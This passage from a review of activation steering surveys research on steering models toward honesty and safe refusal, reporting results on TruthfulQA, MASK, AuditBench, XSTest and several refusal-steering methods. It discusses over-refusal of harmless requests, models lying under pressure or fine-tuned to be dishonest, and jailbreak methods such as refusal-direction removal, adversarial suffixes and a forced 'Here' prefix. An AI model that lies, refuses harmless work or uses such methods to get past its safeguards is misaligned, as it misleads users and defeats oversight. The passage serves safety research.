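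One paper reports that the total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the steering strength α increases. Most individual tokens become more likely, peak and then decline, and tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones. A few tokens keep rising until they account for most of the probability. The useful range of α is where the concept's tokens are already likely but those few do not yet dominate.

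The second result concerns the damage to ordinary prediction, measured by cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity). Near zero,

increase in cross-entropy ≈ Cα²

where C is a positive constant or zero. There is no term in α alone, because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero. This is encouraging for gentle steering, since halving the strength cuts the damage to about a quarter. It also means that in this model, steering never improves average prediction.

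At very high strength, the output stops depending on the prompt. The rescaling before the model's final step removes the vector's large length but keeps its direction, so the next-token probabilities depend on v alone. These probabilities are then nearly the same at every position, which helps explain the repetition. At α = 200, the most likely tokens for a joy vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". For a lying vector, they included "thieves" and "truth", which suggests the vector partly represented lying as a topic.

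Real models mostly followed the S-curve. In some exceptions, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens, and the output degenerated before the concept appeared.

Herbster and colleagues show that the useful range of steering strengths can be narrow. When they steered by addition, the best strength was 4 for honesty but 2 for compassion. At 4 or above, the compassion vector lengthened the average reply from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. At high strengths, MMLU accuracy fell below 25%, the expected score for random guessing on four-option questions.

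Even the best setting for single replies made the model repeat itself in longer conversations. Over ten turns of compassion steering, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18%, while it stayed stable under the mirror rule. A steered model can also remain fluent while losing ability. The honesty setting that lowered the exam score by 13 points still had a coherence score of 89 out of 100, compared with 95 for the unsteered model under an honest prompt. Choosing a steering strength therefore requires testing ability and long conversations as well as fluency.

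Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength α at which the output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the value that produces the most of the trait while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit. In their theory, the best value also varies with the prompt, so any single α is a compromise across prompts.

The broken text may also have a geometric cause. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) examines the days of the week, which a Llama model represents roughly as points around a circle. Moving the hidden state in a straight line from one day to another takes it through the circle's interior, where natural hidden states don't occur. The model's answer then jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day. Moving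 the state along the circle instead changed the answer smoothly from each day to the next. No such circle is known for honesty, so it is unclear how much of the damage from honesty steering comes from leaving a curved region.

### Why adding a vector works at all

Adding a vector to the hidden state is a crude edit, yet it produces the intended behaviour rather than noise. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) explains this using log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model's behaviour matches a concept. If a logistic probe with weights w and bias b can read the concept from the hidden state h, then log odds = w·h + b. Replacing h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector, adds α(w·v) to the log odds, so each unit of α adds the same amount whatever the prompt. For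 unlikely behaviours, log odds and log-probability are nearly equal, so the log-probability also rises roughly linearly with α.

If the unsteered probability is 1% and each unit of α multiplies the odds by 10, then raising α from 0 to 4 in steps of one gives probabilities of 1%, 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. Equal steps in log odds change the probability only slightly near 0% and 100% but a lot in the middle. This is the same S-curve that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived from other assumptions.

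Examples in the prompt also raise the log odds, and Bigelow and colleagues propose that the two effects simply add:

log odds = b + aα + cNᵏ

where N is the number of examples and k is below 1, so each new example counts for less than the one before. The main tests used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and yes-or-no questions about whether it would endorse certain statements, including psychopathic and narcissistic ones. The prompts contained up to 128 examples of an assistant answering in character. Fitted to part of the data, the formula predicted the model's average behaviour at other steering strengths with a correlation of 0.98.

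If the effects of steering and of examples in the prompt add, then steering against a trait only raises the number of examples needed to bring it out, and a long enough prompt can cancel the vector. The trait would also emerge abruptly as examples are added, because probability changes fastest near 50%. A developer who tested the steered model only on short prompts could miss this safety risk.

The linear relationship between steering strength and the trait held for strengths between −3 and 3 for some traits and between −1.5 and 1.5 for others. Beyond those ranges, the trait no longer increased steadily. Steering usually worked at only one layer or a few, and in some models it had no clear effect. The formula also describes averages over many prompts, and it covers one-word answers, which are much simpler than a paragraph of honest prose.

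### Cost, access and what a prompt could do

Once someone has found the settings, steering adds almost no time or memory use. Herbster and colleagues timed their Llama model on four H100 GPUs and measured 60.9 milliseconds per token without steering and between 60.6 and 61.3 with it, a difference within measurement noise. Memory use rose by 0.3 gigabytes from about 142. They generated one reply at a time, so the figures may not hold for a service that handles many users at once. The figures also don't apply to the more compute-intensive contrast vectors.

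Applying the vector requires access to the model's hidden states, which customers of a hosted model lack. Anyone with that access can also make the model less honest by subtracting an honesty vector, or less likely to refuse harmful requests by projecting out a refusal direction. Researchers often do this to show that a model's safety training is fragile, but that doesn't mean a clever prompt could do the same.

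Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered hidden state almost surely matches no hidden state that a prompt could produce. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context window, so there are finitely many prompts, and their hidden states are isolated points in a continuous space. A prompt could reproduce a steered state only if adding the vector to one of these points landed exactly on another.

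The proof treats the squared distance between one prompt's steered state and another prompt's natural state as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. It is then enough to find one choice of weights for which the distance isn't zero. "Almost surely" refers to the random weights from which training starts, and the result still holds after any finite number of training steps.

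The theorem covers random vectors and difference-of-means vectors computed from at least two positive and two negative examples. With only one of each, adding the vector to the negative prompt's last token could reproduce the positive prompt's hidden state exactly. Someone could also construct a vector to force this match, but the hidden states would almost surely differ again at the next token.

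The theorem alone reveals little about how unnatural steered states are, because it would hold even for a vector a millionth of the usual length, too short to change the text noticeably. It also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real computers round. Experiments by Mishra and colleagues on three small models are more informative. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. The algorithm worked on natural states but failed at the first token on every steered one, because the closest natural state was far away.

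The researchers also tried filling the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. With more examples, the model complied more often, but its hidden states moved further from those produced by steering. The researchers take this as evidence that steering is not equivalent to learning from examples. The result doesn't refute the log-odds formula, because the formula predicts only the model's outputs, and different internal computations can produce the same output.

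For the same reason, the theorem doesn't show that prompts are safe. A prompt can get a harmful answer without reproducing a steered hidden state. Mishra and colleagues forced several models to begin their replies with the word "Here" and tested them on 572 harmful requests. For one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the success rate rose from 4% to 93%, close to the 99% that steering achieved. They counted successes by searching the replies for set phrases, so some replies may have been less harmful than the figures suggest. A version of the model with extra safety training resisted the "Here" attack completely, but steering succeeded 91% of the time.

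## Steering toward honesty

Most of the early evidence that steering can make a model more honest comes from TruthfulQA, the test whose questions invite common misconceptions. One of them concerns what scholars used to think about the shape of the Earth. (They thought it was round.)

### Gains on TruthfulQA

Li and colleagues tested inference-time intervention on LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. They edited 48 attention heads, shifting each head's output by 15 standard deviations along that head's truthful direction. The model answered each question in its own words, and two versions of GPT-3, fine-tuned as judges, decided whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The main score multiplies the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones, so that a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment", which is never false.

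The table compares methods that each used 5% of the questions as training data or as examples.

| Method | True × informative (%) | True (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 |
| Inference-time intervention | 43.5 | 49.1 |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Examples plus intervention | 51.4 | 53.5 |

Steering worked better than fine-tuning but worse than a prompt with worked examples, and adding it to that prompt gained only two points. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, from 25.7% to 25.9%, so steering affected what the model wrote more than how it ranked the answers it was given.

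The effect depended on the direction. In a separate comparison, steering along the difference of means raised the main score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while steering along a random direction, with its strength tuned the same way, raised it to only 31.2%.

The gains were larger in two models that other groups had fine-tuned from LLaMA to follow instructions. Alpaca's score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%, and Vicuna's rose from 51.5% to 74.0%. Vicuna became more truthful partly by giving fewer informative answers. Its share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, while its share of informative answers, calculated by dividing the main score by the share of true answers, fell from about 93% to 84%. When Li and colleagues steered LLaMA 7B more strongly, it answered "I have no comment" more often, and beyond a certain strength its main score fell.

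More recent gains are smaller. Pham and colleagues used difference-of-means steering on Llama 3 8B and raised the main score from 34.9% to 37.1%. In Google's smaller Gemma 2 2B, the score rose from 38.5% to 40.6%, even though the share of true answers fell from 70% to 62.5%. The test had only about 40 questions, so that fall amounts to three answers, and none of these differences means much.

Zou and colleagues tested two Llama 2 chat models on the multiple-choice version, in which the model's choice is the answer whose words it gives the highest probability.

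| Method | 7B accuracy (%) | 13B accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Variant of activation addition | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| Fine-tuned add-on matrices | 42.3 | 47.5 |

The researchers extracted the reading vectors from a set of ordinary instructions, so the gains can't come from having seen TruthfulQA's misconceptions. Telling the model to be more truthful did not raise its accuracy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, reading a truthfulness direction from the hidden states and ignoring the model's own choice gave an accuracy of 54.2% at best, and the contrast vector raised the model's accuracy to roughly that level.

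### From true answers to honest ones

A model that had merely learned more facts would also score higher on TruthfulQA, but steering leaves the weights alone, so it is an unlikely way to teach a model facts. Zou and colleagues conclude that the model already had many of the right answers and was dishonest about them. Their argument has four steps:

1. The hidden states contain the correct answer to many questions that the model gets wrong.
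2. The direction that recovers these answers reflects what the model believes.
3. When the model picks a different answer, it asserts something it does not believe, which is dishonest.
4. An honesty vector raises the score by making the model report its beliefs.

The claim that the hidden states contain the answers has the best support. Directions from three sets of examples, none of them TruthfulQA test questions, gave similar accuracy. Evidence that doesn't involve reading hidden states also supports the claim. When the researchers asked the 70-billion-parameter model to describe in words how truthful each answer was, its accuracy rose from 29.9% to 59.2%, but asking the 7-billion-parameter model raised accuracy only from 31.0% to 32.2%. For small models, the evidence therefore comes almost entirely from the directions.

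Calling the contents of that direction a belief requires a further inference, because the direction might instead track something else that true answers share, such as a cautious, debunking tone. The 70-billion-parameter model's answer when asked is better evidence of belief, since asking is also how we find out what a person believes. But the model was answering a different question, and a model can identify which answer a careful reader would rate as truthful without holding any view of its own.

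The step from belief to dishonesty seems to me the weakest of the four, because standard multiple-choice scoring compares the probabilities of several strings of words without requiring the model to assert any of them. A popular misconception appears often in ordinary text, so a model trained to predict text will give it a high probability whatever else its hidden states contain. Zou and colleagues point out that standard accuracy stayed flat as the models grew (31.0%, 35.9% and 29.9%), while accuracy when the models were asked in words climbed (32.2%, 50.3% and 59.2%). They suggest that larger models may be less honest, but larger models may also just be better at predicting common misconceptions.

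The vector comes from contrasting instructions to answer truthfully with instructions to answer untruthfully, so it may encode following an instruction to deceive. Steering away from that could make false answers less likely without making the model report its beliefs. The researchers' separate honesty direction may have the same problem, even though it distinguishes instructed honesty from instructed dishonesty with over 90% accuracy.

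High accuracy on familiar examples is weak evidence that a lie detector will work on new ones. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that models had produced themselves. On new kinds of lies, the detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to look for lying.

The plain instruction to be truthful did not improve accuracy, so the vector must do more than repeat it. But the vector could be improving accuracy rather than honesty. Li and colleagues took the directions and settings they had found on TruthfulQA and applied them to three other tests. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google searches), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on the exam questions of MMLU. There is no obvious reason why a model would answer exam questions on subjects such as college physics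 dishonestly. The researchers think the MMLU gain may be due to a question format similar to TruthfulQA's.

Gains on TruthfulQA show that steering can bring out correct answers that a model would otherwise not give, but they don't establish that the model is honest. Ren and colleagues found that most leading models score high on truthfulness tests and still often lie under pressure. A test of honesty has to measure what the model believes separately from what it says, as their MASK benchmark does.

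### Steering models under pressure to lie

Ren and colleagues report that representation engineering improved honesty on MASK. The most systematic test on small models is by Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, who steered seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether it is better to steer at one layer or to spread the same kind of edit over many. Their method adds a PCA direction at every layer l, with strength

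α(l) = exp(−(l − μ)² / 2σ²)

where μ is the layer at which steering is strongest and σ sets how quickly it fades on either side. With μ = 16 and σ = 4, the strength is 1 at layer 16, about 0.61 at layers 12 and 20, and about 0.14 at layers 8 and 24.

Spreading the edit across layers produced higher honesty than either no steering or single-layer steering in six of the seven models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised honesty from 20.8% to 38.0%. Single-layer steering lowered honesty in two Qwen models, from 27.0% to 24.4% in the 7-billion-parameter version and from 23.4% to 20.9% in the 14-billion-parameter version, while spreading the edit raised it to 33.9% and 30.1%. The exception was Mistral 7B, where single-layer steering raised honesty from 18.9% to 40.7% and spreading the edit raised it only to 32.9%.

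To check that the gain didn't come from adding more steering, the researchers held the total strength fixed in two of the models and changed how they divided it among layers. The bell-shaped schedule beat an even division, a random one, and an even division within a band of neighbouring layers. It also beat fine-tuning small add-on matrices toward the same honest and dishonest targets.

These results are slightly inflated because the researchers tuned their settings on a quarter of MASK and reported scores on the whole benchmark, including that quarter. The failures of single-layer steering are more striking because it had the same advantage. Even at the highest score, 40.7%, most of the model's answers did not count as honest.

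Herbster and colleagues reached much higher levels of honesty with larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. They tested the vector from their 50 training scenarios on 112 new ones in eight categories, with a system prompt instructing the model to deflect. The table gives the average honesty score on these scenarios, from 0 to 100, and the percentage of honest answers on MASK. The last three columns show results for editing rules from the previous section.

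| Test and model | No steering | Addition | Target rule | Mirror rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own scenarios, Llama | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| Own scenarios, Qwen | 31 | 80 | 66 | 54 |
| MASK, Llama | 53.6 | 77.1 | 81.2 | 75.5 |
| MASK, Qwen | 63.2 | 78.8 | 78.4 | 76.0 |

With a closing instruction to report truthfully, the unsteered models scored 93 (Llama) and 94 (Qwen) on the researchers' own scenarios. Addition therefore recovered roughly three quarters of the honesty that the bad instruction had removed, and the mirror rule recovered 55% in Llama and 37% in Qwen. The two threshold rules may have done worse in Qwen because its honest and dishonest hidden states overlap more, which makes it harder to tell which tokens need the edit.

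In these scenarios, the prompt contains the relevant fact, so a model that hides it can't be merely ignorant, as it could be on TruthfulQA. But the scenarios can't show whether the vector promotes honesty or just weakens the instruction to deflect. MASK is a better check because its situations differ from the training scenarios and include producing disinformation and repeating an earlier false claim. The gains on MASK were largest when the model had to report well-known facts or facts given in the prompt, and smaller in the category on statistics.

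The improvement lasted through longer conversations. In 20 further scenarios, a simulated user questioned the steered model over five turns, asking about a different hidden part of a failure each time and pressing harder whenever the answer left something out. Some scenarios came from real scandals, such as Volkswagen's emissions cheating and the false claims of the blood-testing company Theranos. Under all three rules, honesty stayed close to that of a model with an honest prompt. Addition produced the most repetition and the mirror rule the least.

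In Llama, the target rule produced the highest MASK score but also lowered MMLU accuracy the most. The mirror rule scored about 6 points lower on honesty but avoided most of the loss in accuracy. Qwen showed hardly any trade-off, since the target rule lowered its MMLU accuracy by about 0.6 points. On two other benchmarks, addition also made Llama worse at following open-ended instructions and holding a conversation. An operator would have to measure these losses again for each model.

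### Lies without an instruction to lie

Herbster and colleagues also applied the vector to Llama in three settings where the dishonesty does not come from an instruction to deceive.

In the game Among Us, steering only the two impostors, who lie to the rest of the crew, raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the mirror rule. The paper attributes this to honesty rather than worse play because the two rules do not measurably reduce ability. Its own exam results contradict this for the target rule, which lowered the same model's score by 16 points with the same vector. Some of the rise to 95% may therefore come from impostors playing worse, which makes the 80% figure more trustworthy.

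In AuditBench, an AI agent tries to discover a hidden behaviour that a model denies when asked. The agent succeeded in 42–44% of cases without steering, 35–39% with the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool, and 83–91% with the new vector. Both methods steer toward honesty and were tested on the same models, so the gap shows that success depends heavily on how the vector is made and applied.

The third setting was the broadly misaligned model, a Llama that the researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial data. That training lowered its MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering raised it to 79.4% with the target rule and 74.6% with the mirror rule, both above the original score. The vector came from the original model, so the honesty direction apparently survived the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had also raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, and steering lowered it only to 24.2%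 with the target rule and 20.8% with the mirror rule. This is roughly what one would expect of a vector specific to honesty, because a model can give bad advice without lying.

Other researchers had much less success with steering. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published a comparison of honesty techniques on the company's *Alignment Science Blog*. It covered 32 models built to be dishonest in different ways, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, a research digest. The best technique was fine-tuning models on examples of honest answers to prompts that encourage deception, using examples unrelated to the tests. This raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%, according to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a short summary of the same work. Steering ranked well below fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues, who cite the comparison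 as evidence against their own approach, say that steering cut dishonesty by only 15% in that study, compared with 60% in their own MASK results for Llama.

They attribute the difference mostly to the vector's training data and the choice of layer. The AuditBench result makes this plausible, but the two percentages come from different models and different tests. If every answer that wasn't honest was dishonest, Anthropic's fine-tuning cut dishonesty by about half, which is in the same range as the best steering result.

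### Whether dishonest test models are lying

Results on deliberately dishonest models, good or bad, depend on those models actually lying. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned the answer as a reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving argue that many existing test models fail this requirement, which makes earlier results on lie detection hard to interpret. Their post of the same name describes a survey of seven families of such models. For most, they found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. The builders had usually checked that a model behaved as intended, but not that it held the underlying belief.

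This objection is weaker against the AuditBench result. If honesty steering gets a model to disclose a behaviour that it otherwise denies, the information was probably already in the model. The objection is stronger when training teaches the model only wrong answers.

Zolfaghari (2026) studied that case in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, calling it "synthetic dishonesty" to avoid any claim about belief. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, which had 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. One version was trained on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. A linear probe was then used to identify which version had produced a given hidden state. The probe was scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example from one version above a random example from the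 other, so 0.5 is chance. Four models reached 1.000 within the first three layers, and the fifth reached 0.9997.

Two checks undermine these high scores as evidence for an honesty direction. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions while keeping their meaning, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, so the direction depended heavily on the original phrasing. A probe could also almost perfectly distinguish two versions of a model that differed only in which random, unrelated data they had trained on, which shows that fine-tuning leaves a recognisable trace whatever its content. That trace pointed in a different direction from the supposed honesty signal, so it probably doesn't account for all of the signal.

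Steering with the dishonesty direction did not work. A pilot with a fixed strength had negligible or inconsistent effects. A second experiment scaled the vector to each model's hidden states and tested 60 questions at each setting. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the direction at strength 1 raised the share of wrong answers from 53% to 80%, but subtracting it at the same strength also raised the share, to 78%. Much of the text Zolfaghari inspected at these strengths was a few words repeated over and over, and automatic scores for such text mean little.

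The experiment was a poor test of steering, though. At strength 1, the added vector was as long as the average hidden state. Zolfaghari also steered each model at the layer where the probe did best. In four of the five models this was layer 1, 2 or 3, far from the middle layers where steering toward honesty has usually worked.

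## Steering toward safety without refusing harmless requests

Steering a model toward safety means balancing the risk of answering harmful requests against the risk of refusing harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. For example, a model might refuse to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", which only asks how to stop a computer program. Steering more strongly toward refusal usually reduces harmful answers but increases over-refusal.

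*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts that share vocabulary with harmful ones, and 200 harmful counterparts, such as "kill a person" in place of "kill a Python process". With its original system prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 22%. For example, it would not explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fully or partly refused fewer than 2% of the harmless prompts, but it complied with even the most unsafe prompts. Adding a cautious system prompt made it safer but raised its refusals of harmless prompts to 19%. The trade-off isn't always this steep. GPT-4 refused all but one of the harmful prompts and only 8% of the harmless ones. Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to models reacting too strongly to particular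 words.

### Why a constant push leads to blanket refusal

The simplest way to steer toward safety is to add the same refusal vector whatever the user asks. This multiplies the odds of refusal by the same factor for every prompt, according to the log-odds formula of Bigelow and colleagues. Suppose a model refuses 30% of disguised harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Getting it to refuse 95% of the disguised harmful requests requires multiplying the odds by 44, which would also make it refuse almost half of the harmless ones.

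*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a constant refusal vector on real models, using seven kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards). The vector made Llama 3.1 8B refuse every jailbreak, but cut its compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts from 92% to 4%. In Gemma 2 9B, compliance fell from 82% to 6%. Qwen2.5 7B seemed to do better, complying with 72% of the harmless prompts, but its accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 96% to 1%. Any direct attempt at an answer counts as compliance, so many of its compliant answers may have been useless.

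Stronger steering doesn't always make a model safer. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two small Qwen3 models refused harmful requests most often at moderate steering strength, and their refusal rate fell to nearly zero as the strength increased further. The larger model refused up to about 52% of harmless XSTest prompts.

### An early attempt to use the model's own judgement

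In 2023, Zou and colleagues tried to make steering depend on whether the model's hidden states already marked a request as harmful. They extracted a harmfulness direction from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions, using the chat model Vicuna-13B. The direction correctly classified over 90% of new instructions, even when they came with a jailbreak. The hidden states therefore still separated harmful requests from harmless ones when the model was answering the harmful ones.

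The researchers compared plain addition with the piecewise rule, which makes positive readings more positive and negative readings more negative. They tested both on 500 new instructions, half of them harmful. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless instructions the model followed, then the percentage of harmful ones it refused. The adversarial suffix is a string of apparent nonsense, found by automated search, that gets past safeguards.

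| Edit | Ordinary prompts | Hand-written jailbreak | Adversarial suffix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94 / 99 | 98 / 65 | 98 / 16 |
| Plain addition | 86 / 99 | 95 / 78 | 92 / 81 |
| Piecewise rule | 88 / 99 | 96 / 84 | 92 / 83 |

Both edits blocked most of the attacks. On ordinary prompts, they made the model less helpful but no safer, because it already refused nearly every harmful request. The piecewise rule did only slightly better than addition. Its advantage against the suffix, 83% to 81%, is about five instructions. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since it used one old model and two fixed attacks.

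### Steering only when a prompt looks harmful

A more direct remedy is to put a switch in front of the refusal vector. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, call their version CAST. It uses a refusal vector v and a condition vector c, which represents the kind of prompt that should trigger steering:

h′ = h + f(s) · αv

Here s is the cosine similarity between the hidden state h and its projection onto c, which is the part of h that lies along c. The switch f(s) is 1 if s is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. For example, if h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and s is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 turns steering on. If h = (1, 4) instead, s is about 0.24 and steering stays off. This example leaves out a non-linear step that the researchers add in practice.

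To build the refusal vector, the researchers contrasted refusing and compliant openings, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me", attached to the same 100 harmless instructions. For the condition vector, they contrasted 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with ordinary instructions. They then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the two groups, and for whether to steer above or below that threshold. In one model, the best rule was to steer when s at layer 7 fell below 0.048.

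They tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

How useful this steering is depends on what share of requests are harmful. If 1% of 10,000 requests were harmful, steering would make the Qwen model refuse about 45 more harmful requests and about 218 more harmless ones, or roughly five extra wrong refusals for each extra correct one.

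An operator can also combine conditions, as in "refuse if the prompt is about hate speech or legal advice", or reverse one so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. Reversed conditions worked better for subjects far from the others in meaning. Hate speech, for example, was easier to separate than legal opinion.

The harmless test prompts were easy, though. They came from the same collection of everyday instructions as the harmless training prompts, and one was a request for two countries that use the euro. A switch could pass this test even if it couldn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

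Sheng and colleagues found that the switch could also fail on harmless prompts unlike those in its training data. When they applied CAST to three models, accuracy on two sets of maths problems fell to zero in all three. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the problems were on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them. Conditional steering could avoid this failure with a different choice of examples and threshold, but the result shows that a condition that separates two sets of training prompts can misclassify a third set.

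If a detector decides when to steer, the steering may add no protection. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) used a detector to switch on a refusal vector, and found this defence no stronger or weaker than returning a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fired. Steering would need some other advantage, such as a more useful reply, to be worthwhile. To make replies more useful, *ALTSTEER* (2026) combines a refusal vector with one that encourages the model to suggest a safe alternative. The refusal vector alone let through the smallest amount of harmful content but rarely produced an alternative. The second vector alone produced many more alternatives but let through the largest amount of harmful content.

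### Leaving harmless hidden states unchanged

AlphaSteer, the method that Sheng and colleagues propose, has no switch. It computes a different steering vector for each hidden state by multiplying the state by a matrix Δ:

h′ = h + λΔh

where λ is the steering strength. The matrix should satisfy two conditions. For harmless prompts, Δh should be close to zero, so that steering does nothing. For harmful prompts, Δh should be close to the refusal vector r.

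The first condition relies on the null space of the harmless hidden states, which is the set of directions orthogonal to all of those states. Let the columns of a matrix H_b be the hidden states of many harmless prompts. The null space is spanned by the eigenvectors of H_b H_bᵀ whose eigenvalues are zero. If the columns of U are an orthonormal basis of these eigenvectors, then P = UUᵀ keeps only the part of a hidden state that lies in the null space. Setting Δ = WP, for any matrix W, guarantees that ΔH_b = WPH_b = 0.

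The second condition determines W. Let H_m hold the hidden states of harmful prompts, and let R hold a copy of r for each of them. The method chooses the W that minimises

‖WPH_m − R‖² + β‖WP‖²

The first term is the error in reproducing the refusal vector, and the second penalises large matrices to prevent overfitting. The problem has an exact solution, so it needs no gradient training. Computing the solution took 90 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, while fine-tuning the model to refuse took 20 minutes on the same amount of data.

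Suppose hidden states have two dimensions, every harmless training state lies on the first axis, such as (2, 0) and (5, 0), and a harmful state is at (3, 2). P removes the first number and keeps the second. Without the penalty, the solution is Δ(x, y) = (y/2)r. Steering then adds the whole refusal vector r to the harmful state and nothing to (5, 0). But it adds half the refusal vector to a new harmless prompt at (4, 1), because that prompt has a component that the harmless training states lacked. The guarantee therefore covers only hidden states like those in the sample.

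Even for the sample, the guarantee is only approximate in practice. With about 14,000 harmless prompts and a few thousand dimensions, there may be no direction in which every reading is exactly zero. The researchers therefore treat the readings as zero in the 60% of directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

The method was tested on jailbreaks of 100 harmful questions, with kinds of attack that were not in the training data. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

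| Method | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless XSTest prompts answered (%) | Grade-school maths accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 48.0 | 92.4 | 81 |
| Constant refusal vector | 100.0 | 4.0 | 65 |
| CAST | 80.6 | 90.0 | 0 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 91.2 | 84 |

AlphaSteer raised refusals of jailbreaks from 21% to 97% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 25% to 98% in Gemma 2 9B, while compliance with harmless prompts fell by less than 3 points in both. It did worst on requests written in code or cipher, of which the Llama model refused only 63%. Removing all maths problems from the harmless training data hardly changed maths accuracy in Llama or Gemma, though it lowered Qwen's score on grade-school problems from 95% to 91%. This suggests that the null space of everyday prompts covers at least some other kinds of harmless prompt.

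### Harder tests with near neighbours

XSTest's harmless prompts share words with harmful requests in general. A more demanding test uses harmless prompts that closely resemble a particular harmful request the model wrongly answered. For *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 50 such failures for each of eight models. From each failure they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless neighbours, five that kept the original request's structure and five that reused its dangerous words.

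The researchers compared a constant refusal vector with CAST, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer, three methods whose steering depends on the prompt. AdaSteer sets two strengths for each prompt, one pushing toward refusal and the other back toward compliance. A classifier labeled each reply as a refusal or not, and its labels matched those of human annotators 93% of the time. The table shows results averaged over four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

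| Method | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless neighbours answered (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 30.4 | 98.4 |
| Constant refusal vector | 90.2 | 51.5 |
| CAST | 72.5 | 80.3 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3 | 83.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8 | 89.7 |

Models steered with any of the three prompt-dependent methods answered far more of the harmless neighbours than models steered with the constant vector, but still far fewer than unsteered models. On Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer reduced the share of harmless neighbours answered from 97% to 74%. In its developers' test of the same model, the loss on XSTest was about 1 point. The two studies trained the method on different data, but the difficulty of the harmless prompts probably explains much of the gap.

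Most of AlphaSteer's mistakes on this Llama model were refusals of harmless prompts that shared a harmful prompt's structure rather than its wording. Some of the original requests were multiple-choice, so the method may have learned to associate that format with harm.

General ability tests can miss this kind of damage. CAST lowered the Llama model's MMLU score by less than 0.1 points, but the share of harmless neighbours the model answered fell by 26 points. By contrast, AlphaSteer lowered Mistral 7B's MMLU score by 10 points, but the share of harmless neighbours it answered fell by only 3 points.

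The ranking of methods also changed in Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model with 109 billion parameters. AlphaSteer refused 80% of the harmful prompts, the most of any method, but answered only 75% of the harmless neighbours, the fewest. The constant vector refused 63% of the harmful prompts and answered 95% of the neighbours. Canesse and colleagues tuned the methods on separate validation prompts, so the best settings for different models may strike different balances between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

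### Steering against over-refusal

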